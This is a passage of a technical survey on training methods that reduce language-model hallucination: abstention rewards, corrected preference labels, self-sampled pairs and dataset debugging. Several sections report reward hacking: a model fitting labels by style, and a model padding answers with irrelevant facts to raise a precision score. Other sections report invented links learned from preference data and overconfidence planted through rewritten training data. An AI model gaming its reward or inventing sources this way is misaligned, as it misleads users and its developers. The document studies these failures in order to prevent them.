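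This result is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' evidence that a copied habit of answering doesn't explain forgetting. They measured facts the model knew before fine-tuning, while the effect here is strongest on questions it could never answer. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may both make a model forget what it knew and teach it to answer when it doesn't know.

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to answer unfamiliar questions with whatever response earns the most reward on average across them. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $5q - 3$ on average. When abstaining also earned −3, even a poor guess had a higher expected reward than abstaining, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, guessing had the higher expected reward only if $q$ was above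 0.6, and the model increasingly abstained.

A reward model also has a default rating for unfamiliar answers. If all the unfamiliar answers in its training set were true, it learned to rate unfamiliar answers as true, and reinforcement learning with such a model can reward invented details. Kang and colleagues avoided this by generating the reward model's examples with Llama 2 7B, the model they were training. Llama tends to answer unfamiliar questions incorrectly, so most of the unfamiliar examples received low scores. They trained a second reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which can state true facts that are unfamiliar to Llama.

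| Share of true facts in Llama 2's answers | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

Both reward models were trained on 10,000 labelled examples, using the same prompts and automatic fact-checker, so the gap between the last two rows comes from the source of the answers. The models in those rows produced about the same number of true facts, but the last model produced far fewer false ones. It was also vaguer on unfamiliar subjects. For the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model supplied a town and the sisters' names, while the last model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

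### R-Tuning

R-Tuning is an early form of relabelling that *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes as broadly adopted. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once, then put the questions it got wrong into an "uncertain" set. For these questions, their main version keeps the true answer as the target and adds "I am unsure", so the model still trains on unfamiliar facts. Later studies use the name for a variant that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

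The headline accuracies make R-Tuning look better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues scored the R-tuned model only on the questions it answered but scored ordinary fine-tuning on all questions. They also measured how well each model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but by more than three points only in the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

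### TruthRL: separate rewards for errors and abstentions

Relabelling sets the list of unknown questions before training starts, but training changes which questions the model can answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

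For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a language model grades them. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. The table shows the advantages for groups of four answers.

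| Group of four answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of "I don't know" | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right, one abstention | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |
| One right, one abstention, two wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| One abstention, three wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Training therefore discourages the model from abstaining on questions it usually gets right and encourages it to abstain on those it usually gets wrong, without anyone sorting the questions beforehand. If abstentions also earned −1, all four rewards in the last group would be equal and the model would learn nothing from that group.

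Wei and colleagues trained models on one question set, CRAG, and tested them on four. The table gives closed-book averages in percent. The models abstained on the remaining questions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B: right | Qwen 2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 21.3 | 78.7 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
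| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstentions | 36.7 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 70.6 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

TruthRL left Llama with 3% fewer right answers than before the training, and Qwen with 18% fewer. But the same training without a separate reward for abstentions would have raised the number of right answers. Compared with that baseline, TruthRL produced 16% fewer right answers for Llama and 35% fewer for Qwen. The abstract's headline figure, a fall in hallucination from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a different setting, in which Llama was given retrieved documents and its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

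Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question to find the questions the model never got right, and rewarded abstention on those with +1. With documents available, this sorting left the error rate almost unchanged (18.9%, compared with 18.8% without it) and slightly lowered the number of right answers. They suggest that the sorting was out of date once training had begun. Changing the grader had a much larger effect. When a simple script replaced the language model that graded the answers, Llama abstained on almost everything and gave practically no right answers, presumably because the script rejected so many good answers that answering earned less reward than abstaining.

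Relabelled SFT can also hurt performance on tasks other than factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained with it declined to answer 91% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. TruthRL's accuracy was 84.6%.

The gains were smaller in a larger model. With documents available, TruthRL lowered the error rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 28.6% to 21.0%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 51%.

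### Withheld answers and the "utility tax"

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most progress on closed-book questions has come from expanding models' factual knowledge, and little from improving their ability to recognise the limits of that knowledge. A model that is poor at separating knowledge from guesses can cut its errors only by also withholding many valid answers, a loss they call the utility tax.

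Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. That decision requires discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination, and in the studies they reviewed it was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

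In one simulation, a well-calibrated model had an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers. If the 5% is a share of all questions, which fits the stated AUROC, the model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong answers per 100 questions to 36 right and 5 wrong, so about one in eight of its remaining answers would be false. The loss of valid answers falls to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

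Yona and colleagues also plotted results that Haas and colleagues published for leading models on SimpleQA Verified. The plot compares the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. The two shares are equal for a model that never abstains, and they are nearly equal for most of the models plotted. The models whose attempted answers are more reliable abstain a lot and get fewer questions right overall, and no model scores high on both measures.

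This evidence is weaker than the simulation suggests, because each model appears at only one point and the models differ in much more than their willingness to abstain. The plot is also dated. Its best F-score was 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, a different test, about 87% of Claude Fable 5.2's attempted answers are right. That would fit the claim that progress comes from knowing more, because the model still answers more than half of the questions it can't get right.

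TruthRL's results appear to fit the same pattern, even though Llama lost so few right answers. Compared with the model that earned −1 for abstentions, Llama trained with TruthRL kept 84% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. If confidence follows bell curves, these figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.85, and Qwen's to about 0.82. Both values are at the upper end of the range that Yona and colleagues report.

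They propose that models hedge instead of abstaining. A model that abstains on 100 questions where its answer is 60% likely to be right loses about 60 right answers. Hedging, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra", keeps those answers and warns the reader that they may be wrong. Their definition of hallucination excludes hedged errors, so part of the improvement comes from the definition. The hedge also has to reflect the model's actual uncertainty about that answer, which current models express badly.

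### A limit set by what the model has stored

Better training might improve discrimination, but Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, prove that there is a limit. Imagine a long list of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a day of the year. A few of them, picked at random, are true, and the model sees all the true ones in training. It then gives every claim a score and accepts those above some threshold. Let $\alpha$, the *recall*, be the share of true claims it accepts, and $\beta$ the share of false claims it accepts. If the scores contain $b$ bits of information per fact about which claims are true, and true claims are a tiny part of the list, then

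$$\beta \;\ge\; 2^{-\frac{b + h(\alpha)}{\alpha}}, \qquad h(\alpha) = -\alpha\log_2\alpha - (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha)$$

The correction $h(\alpha)$ is zero at perfect recall and never more than 1. Suppose the model has stored 3 bits about each person's birthday, which can narrow 365 dates down to an eighth, or about 46. To be certain of accepting the right date, the model must also accept the other 45.

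| Share of true birthdays accepted | Smallest possible share of false dates accepted, with 3 bits per fact | False dates per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 45 |
| 90% | 6.9% | 25 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1.4 |

A model can get below 12.5% only by rejecting some true birthdays. No threshold avoids this, because a threshold can't add information to the scores. Training a model to say "I don't know" can help it make better use of what it has stored, but doesn't teach it any more birthdays.

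The theorem assumes facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be predicted from people's names. Other facts are partly predictable. A person's name may be a clue to their country of birth, for example, and a model can use such clues to reject claims about people it has stored nothing about. Xu and colleagues extend the result to a world with both rules and arbitrary facts, which share the same storage budget. They trained small models, with 0.7 to 18 million parameters, on 24,704 arbitrary facts plus others that followed from rules. At a given size, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than those with 16 or 256 to learn, and the problem was smaller in larger models.

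The bound falls quickly as a model stores more. With 20 bits per fact, it allows a model to recall every fact while accepting only one in a million false claims. The bound therefore matters for facts that the model has stored poorly, and it doesn't show how close current models are to the limit. $\beta$ also isn't one of the usual hallucination rates, because a model answering a question picks one date instead of accepting a whole set.

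### Looking up or asking instead

A model that lacks the information to answer a question can sometimes get it elsewhere. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, accept "I don't know" as the right response to a question nobody can answer, such as what the weather will be in 2050. For an answerable question, they argue, the model should identify why it is uncertain and respond accordingly, by searching if it lacks documents, asking the user if the question is ambiguous, or reasoning in more steps if the question is too hard.

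Their benchmark, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases, each with one of these three causes. GPT-4o identified the cause in 49% of cases, and the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, in 55%. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 38%. Llama-3-70B scored 41% and almost always gave that answer. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions, but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of those that were too hard. A model that makes this error might respond to a clear request for the best yoga class in New York by asking whether the user meant London, because it was given irrelevant documents about London.

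Liu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 61% by having it first write a follow-up question and then use that question to judge the cause. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to write these questions, using a version of DPO that marks a question as chosen if it led to a correct final answer. With GPT-4o judging the cause, accuracy was 54.3% before training, 58.5% after ordinary DPO and 60.6% after their version. The gain over ordinary DPO is about 14 cases out of 650.

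Wei and colleagues tested older models, but their results also suggest that models still need to abstain when they can look things up. Before TruthRL training, retrieved documents raised Llama's right answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but also raised its errors slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. After training, the same documents raised right answers from 31.0% to 44.4% and reduced errors from 20.5% to 18.8%.

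### Comparing errors at equal numbers of right answers

A model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions, so Yona and colleagues recommend comparing how many right answers two models give at the same error rate. Evaluators can also compare errors at the same number of right answers. They rank the baseline model's answers by confidence, for example by how often the model repeats an answer when sampled again. They then withhold the least confident answers until both models have the same number of right answers, and count the errors that remain.

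Models A and B from the section on measurement show how much this can change the conclusion. The third row is based on the assumption that A's confidence scores follow bell curves and have an AUROC of 0.79, a typical value in the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 |
| Model A, withholding answers at random | 45 | 27 |
| Model A, withholding its least confident answers | 45 | 17 |
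| Model B | 45 | 15 |

If B is a fine-tuned version of A, fine-tuning removed 15 errors, but applying a confidence threshold to A would have removed 13 while losing the same number of right answers.

Some of Wei and colleagues' results allow this comparison without any withholding. They also trained Llama with DPO in several rounds, collecting new preference pairs after each one. With documents available, the best round gave 44.3% right answers and 31.7% wrong ones, while TruthRL gave 44.4% and 18.8%, so TruthRL was better at choosing which questions to answer. A rule for choosing which questions to relabel should be compared with a baseline model trained on a random sample with the same relabelling, and the baseline should also be allowed to withhold its least confident answers.

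## What preference labels teach about factual accuracy

Preference pairs can reduce hallucination by teaching a model to distinguish a true statement from a fluent false one. But judges who like confident, detailed answers will sometimes choose the false one, and training on those labels can increase hallucination.

### Ranking answers by factuality scores

In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced FactTune, which creates preference labels with an automatic fact-checker instead of human comparisons. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, such as a request for a biography. A scorer like FActScore measures the share of supported claims in each answer, and the higher-scoring answer in a pair becomes the chosen one.

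In FLAME (2024), Lin and colleagues tried to improve the training text by giving the model retrieved documents while it wrote. The text became more factual, but training on it produced a less factual model. They attribute this to facts in the documents that the model hasn't stored. That would also explain why Wikipedia text gave poor results in Newman and colleagues' experiments. They also observed that the usual reward functions give higher scores to long, detailed answers, which encourages hallucination. FLAME therefore rewards factuality separately from following instructions.

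### F-DPO: correcting the labels

Chaduvula and colleagues correct existing preference data. Their method, F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO), needs one extra label per answer, $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. They built their dataset in four steps.

1. **Label.** They took about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public dataset with preferences from people and from models. GPT-4o-mini assigned $h$ to every answer.
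2. **Add false answers.** A language model rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors, while keeping them fluent and confident.
3. **Balance.** The final set has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000, one answer is factual and the other isn't. Both answers are factual in 15,000 and both are false in 10,000.
4. **Flip.** They swapped the labels wherever only the rejected answer was factual.

The training loss adds a margin. With $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ as in the DPO loss,

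$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda\,g)\big)\right], \qquad g = h_l - h_w$$

After flipping, $g$ is 1 for pairs that contrast a factual answer with a false one and 0 for all other pairs, which use the ordinary DPO loss. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 100, so the loss on a contrasting pair falls to an ordinary pair's starting loss only when the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$, reaches 100.

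### The same pairs with different labels

The researchers trained seven open models that already followed instructions and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then rated each model's answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10, and ratings below 5 counted as hallucinations. The table gives hallucination rates in percent. The two middle columns, which separate flipping from the margin, cover only five of the models.

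| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with flipping | DPO with margin | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | – | – | 30.0 |
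| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | – | – | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO raised hallucination in five of the seven models. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to labels that reward fluency and confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Flipping labels to correct them tests this explanation directly, because it changes only which answer is labeled "chosen" and keeps the questions, answers and loss the same. In Qwen2-7B, the original labels raised hallucination from 18.2% to 23.8%, while the corrected labels lowered it to 17.6%. Flipping reduced hallucination in all five models, though in Llama-3-8B it did little more than reverse the increase from ordinary DPO.

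Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 prompts. If so, some of the differences are within the noise, such as the rise from 7.2% to 8.0% in Qwen2.5-14B, which amounts to four answers. The rises in Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are about twice their standard errors. The agreement between models is better evidence than any single row.

For Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary DPO left about 40 hallucinated answers in 500, flipping left 18, the margin left 16, and the two combined left 4. In Gemma-2-9B, flipping alone did better than the full method by two answers, and the margin alone barely improved on ordinary DPO. Gemma-2-2B did worse after F-DPO than before any training. The margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B deserve some caution because they are identical on all three reported measures, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

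The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with three random seeds for each method. Hallucination averaged 41.3% after ordinary DPO and 29.2% after F-DPO, with standard errors below one percentage point, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the difference.

### How the margin selects pairs

The gradient of the DPO loss gives each pair a weight, which shrinks as training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. In F-DPO, this weight is $\sigma(\beta(\lambda g - (\Delta_w - \Delta_l)))$, so the margin's effect depends on $\beta$. Chaduvula and colleagues don't state the $\beta$ they used. They trained with the software library TRL, whose documentation page *DPO Trainer* lists a default of 0.1, and the table uses this value on the assumption that they kept it. The last column applies the weights to the 45,000 pairs, of which 44% are contrasting.

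| Lead of the chosen answer ($\Delta_w - \Delta_l$) | Weight of an ordinary pair | Weight of a contrasting pair | Contrasting pairs' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 99% |

A contrasting pair starts with twice the weight of an ordinary one. As training widens the lead, ordinary pairs lose weight, while contrasting pairs keep almost all of theirs. The loss therefore gradually favors contrasting pairs, even though every pair stays in the dataset. In practice, the lead would grow faster in some pairs than in others, so the shares are only illustrative.

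With the same $\beta$, a margin of 10 would give contrasting pairs a starting weight of 0.73. Raising the margin above 100 could hardly increase the weight, which fits the researchers' report of diminishing returns beyond that point. But if they used a $\beta$ of 0.01, their margin of 100 would have given a starting weight of only 0.73.

The formula also affects unflipped mislabelled pairs. When the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, $g$ is −1 and the starting weight is about 0.00005. If the researchers used the formula unchanged in the margin-only runs, they practically removed these pairs from training, whereas flipping reused them with the right label. Part of the margin's benefit would then come from filtering. This filtering depends on factuality labels, so the benefit doesn't show that one could choose good pairs without them.

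### Fewer pairs, or different ones

Two further tests in the same paper varied the data. Qwen2.5-14B had a hallucination rate of 5.0% after F-DPO on a quarter of the pairs, 1.2% on half and 1.2% on all of them. (The main results give 0.8% for the full set, a difference of about two answers.) The average factuality rating still rose slightly, from 8.73 with half the pairs to 8.86 with all of them. For this model, labelling half the pairs would have given the same hallucination rate.

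The other test removed the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were false. These pairs might seem harmful because they train the model to prefer one false answer to another. The table compares hallucination rates (%) after F-DPO.

| Model | All 45,000 pairs | Without pairs of two false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.4 | 17.6 |
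| Gemma-2-9B | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Hallucination fell in two models and rose in three. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that the pairs are worth keeping because they teach other qualities that indirectly help factuality. The evidence for this is weak, because the average factuality rating rose in four of the five models when the pairs were removed. Removing 10,000 random pairs would have shown whether the type of pair mattered.

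Dropping these pairs changed hallucination by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. In the same five models, replacing ordinary DPO with F-DPO changed it by 2.4 to 21.8 points.

### One judge for labels and results

GPT-4o-mini both labelled F-DPO's training data and scored the finished models. Its ratings agreed well with human annotations on a sample of outputs (a correlation of 0.8), but a model trained on its labels can still learn to avoid whatever GPT-4o-mini rates poorly. The labelling prompt defined an answer as hallucinated if it was "vague, incomplete, unsupported, or unverifiable", so F-DPO penalises more than false statements.

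The published examples show that the factuality ratings can depend on more than factual accuracy. One prompt asked for a character who would explain how to break an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied, and the judge gave it a factuality rating of 1, partly for promoting illegal and unethical actions. The F-DPO model refused and received a 9. Some of the measured drop in hallucination may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

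F-DPO reduced hallucination much less on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, than on the held-out prompts. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts, had a hallucination rate of only 1.7% on AlpacaEval before training, and F-DPO raised it to 3.0%. Compared with the models before this training, F-DPO lowered the rate for four models and raised it for three, mostly by small amounts. Compared with ordinary DPO, it lowered the rate for six of the seven. Correcting the labels therefore still helped on new prompts, but often only by preventing the harm from ordinary DPO.

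The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, doesn't need a judge. Qwen2.5-14B preferred the true answer on 50.0% of 500 questions before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. SFT on factually correct demonstrations lowered the figure to 39.3%. Multiple choice favours methods like F-DPO because it compares the probabilities of true and false answers, which is what they train. It doesn't measure how often the model would state the false answer when writing freely.

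### Pairs sampled from the model itself

The answers in Skywork come from sources other than the model being trained. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate both answers in each pair with the model being trained and label them by comparing them with a reference answer. The published version, *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*, calls the method PKUE.

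The questions come from FactualBench, a set of 181,176 Chinese questions that the researchers built from an online encyclopedia. They used only entries with at least half a million views, whose facts a model has probably seen in pretraining. The model writes eight answers to each question at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random. A verifier model marks each answer right or wrong. Any right answer can be paired with any wrong answer to the same question, and DPO trains on at most eight of these pairs per question.

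This procedure selects questions, though the researchers didn't design it to. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong produces no pairs. With $k$ right answers out of eight, there are $k(8-k)$ possible pairs, so one right answer gives seven and four give 16. The cap of eight pairs per question evens out these counts. Training therefore uses only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, much like Gekhman and colleagues' MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts. The label indicates which of the model's own answers to prefer.

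Training on 24,000 randomly drawn questions raised accuracy on the test questions from 56.3% to 58.8% in Qwen2-7B and from 48.2% to 57.4% in Baichuan1, an older Chinese model. Before training, the models avoided answering only about 1% of these questions, so higher accuracy should mostly mean fewer false answers. When Zhang and colleagues reran FactTune and FLAME on both models, accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +2.9 points. This comparison favours the new method because its training questions were of the same kind as the test questions, while the older methods used open-ended prompts. On TruthfulQA, FactTune and the new method both brought Qwen2-7B to 54.5%.

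More generally, gains in factual accuracy are hard to carry over to new kinds of questions. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues evaluated several preference-learning algorithms and found at best minimal factuality gains on data unlike the training data.

Training on more questions from FactualBench brought little extra benefit. Baichuan1 reached an accuracy of 58.3% when trained on all 177,714 available questions, but training on a random 14% of them achieved nine-tenths of the improvement. A selection method could reduce the cost of labelling this dataset further, but the random sample's accuracy was already less than a percentage point below the full set's.

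### True labels that made a model worse

Zhang and colleagues also varied where the answers in each pair came from. In every DPO condition, the chosen answers were generally right and the rejected ones wrong, but the results varied widely. The table gives Baichuan1's accuracy on FactualBench in percent.

| Training | Chosen or target answers | Rejected answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.2 |
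| DPO | The model's own | The model's own | 58.3 |
| DPO | GPT-4's | GPT-4's | 49.1 |
| DPO | The model's own, written with the encyclopedia text | The model's own | 18.2 |
| DPO | GPT-4's | The model's own | 5.4 |
| SFT | The model's own | – | 51.3 |
| SFT | GPT-4's | – | 55.9 |

When the preference pairs set right answers from GPT-4 against wrong answers from the model itself, accuracy fell to 5.4%. The researchers call this reward hacking. GPT-4's reference answers were shorter than the model's own, so the model could fit every label by style alone, without learning which facts were true. DPO can also make both answers less probable, which suppresses the model's usual way of answering without teaching it a working alternative.

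The condition with encyclopedia text resembles FLAME's experiment with retrieved documents. The same model wrote both answers, but the encyclopedia text evidently changed the chosen answers enough to cause a similar collapse. Using GPT-4 to write both answers avoided the collapse but barely improved Baichuan1's accuracy. For Qwen2-7B, pairs written entirely by Baichuan1 worked nearly as well as Qwen2-7B's own (58.2% compared with 58.8%), so on-policy data may matter less than taking both answers from the same source.

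SFT on GPT-4's answers has good results in the table, but it cut Baichuan1's score on AlignBench, a general test of Chinese-language skills, from 5.0 to 3.7 out of 10. In Qwen2-7B it also lowered factual accuracy, from 56.3% to 50.4%. DPO on the model's own pairs improved AlignBench scores in both models. Comparing SFT and DPO on self-written answers gives some idea of what the rejected answers contribute. SFT on the right answers alone added 3.1 points to Baichuan1's accuracy, while DPO added 9.1 even with the smaller set of questions.

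### Labels for single sentences

In a long answer, one preference label covers many claims. Suppose two answers have ten sentences each, with eight true in the chosen answer and five true in the rejected one. Standard DPO makes the whole chosen answer more probable, including its two false sentences, and the whole rejected answer less probable, including its five true ones. Even though the label is correct about which answer is better, training on it changes the probability of seven of the 20 sentences in the wrong direction.

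Mask-DPO (2025) removes those seven from the loss. It labels each sentence and trains only on true sentences in the chosen answer and false ones in the rejected answer. This raised one open model's FActScore on biographies from 30.3% to 39.4%, although training had not included that task. Adding topics to the training set also helped more than adding questions about the same topics, a rare finding about the choice of data rather than the labels. The drawback is that someone or something has to check every sentence, which Chaduvula and colleagues cite as a reason to use one label per answer.

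### Matching the length of the two answers

Automatic fact-checkers tend to score shorter answers higher, so DPO on their rankings can teach a model to be brief. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) counter this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* with a rule for choosing preference pairs. They had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, reasoning step by step before each answer. They measured each answer's *precision*, the share of its claims that were supported, using VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them with web searches.

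From each set of ten, they picked the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and that the lengths satisfied

$$\left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1$$

where $l_c$ and $l_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. A chosen answer of 300 words could go with a rejected one of 273 to 333 words. Prompts without such a pair dropped out, which left 3,700 pairs.

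They compared DPO on these pairs with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm also used in TruthRL. All DPO and GRPO runs started from a model that had learned the reasoning format through SFT. The table gives averages over six tests with long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
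|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| SFT on the most precise of ten answers | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Matching lengths appears to have kept DPO from reducing the number of supported claims. The DPO model's answers contained slightly more of them than the original model's, whereas SFT without length matching had cut the number by a quarter. But GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers only 37.8% of the time. The labels rewarded only precision, so the training did nothing to preserve other qualities.

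The GRPO runs show what can go wrong. Their full reward for an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The terms reward precision, detail and relevance. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73 for precision, and adding 30 true but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.85. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. With $\mu = 0.1$, an answer that loses the relevance comparison receives 0.1 less reward, which cancels most of the gain from such padding. In the table, adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%.

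The most precise model in the table also got the least favorable judgments from GPT-4o. It would have ranked first in a study that reported only the share of false claims. Chen and colleagues had no human ratings, and they trained with a faster version of VeriScore and evaluated with the standard one, so some of the precision gains may reflect what this kind of checker accepts.

They also didn't compare their rule for picking pairs with picking pairs at random from the same answers. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain from 55.9% to 67.8% came from labelling by precision and how much came from choosing the pairs with the largest gaps.

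### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A developer could avoid some of these surprises by checking a preference dataset before training on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat the reward behind a set of labels as a combination of many concepts, such as helpfulness, formality or the presence of links. If $c_i(x,y)$ measures how strongly answer $y$ expresses concept $i$, and the concepts are independent, the best solution to the training problem, $\pi^*$, sets the relative probability of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to

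$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\,\prod_i \left(\frac{c_i(x,y_1)}{c_i(x,y_2)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. If one answer scores 10% higher than another on a single concept, training makes it 2.6 times as probable relative to the other as before ($1.1^{10}$). A concept that happens to accompany good answers can therefore become much more common, although nobody meant to reward it.

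To find such concepts, the researchers run the chosen and rejected answers through a model and use a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activations into separate features. They then test which features differ significantly between the two groups. Goodfire, the company behind the work, reports in its summary *Predictive Data Debugging* that predictions based on these differences matched what models learned from DPO with an $R^2$ of 0.9. That figure covers changes in behaviour generally, not hallucination rates on factual questions.

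One of its findings concerns false statements. Most of the experiments used Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs for training the Olmo models. After DPO on this data, a model gave many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. The labels had rewarded answers that looked well sourced, but when the researchers inspected the links, almost all were invented.

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways of stopping a model from learning an unwanted concept. The first removes the examples or words that teach the concept. The second and third prompt the model to show the concept during training, or shift its activations towards it, so that the prompt or the shift accounts for the concept and the model doesn't have to learn it. The fourth subtracts a score for the concept from the reward. They planted traits, including overconfidence, in Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting 5%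 of the SFT answers and, for 5% of the DPO prompts, creating new preference pairs in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. This was enough to instil each trait, and the interventions substantially reduced it. Removing individual words was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer.

The invented links were harder to remove than the planted traits. The interventions made them less common, but they were still more common than before DPO. Goodfire expects that a fix will require rewriting some of the data or adding reinforcement learning aimed at hallucination.

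## Scoring questions and answer pairs by uncertainty

When experts have to check the answers, developers can often label only part of a pool of examples. *Active learning* uses the current model to choose that part, usually by favouring examples on which the model seems uncertain. Uncertainty can be measured by how much the model's sampled answers vary, how close two answers are in its ranking, or how much several reward models disagree about them, and each measure leads to a different selection.

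### Entropy of the sampled answers

*Predictive entropy* is the average negative log-probability of the answers a model gives to a question $x$. Muldrew and colleagues estimate it from $N = 8$ sampled answers:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(n)} \mid x\big)$$

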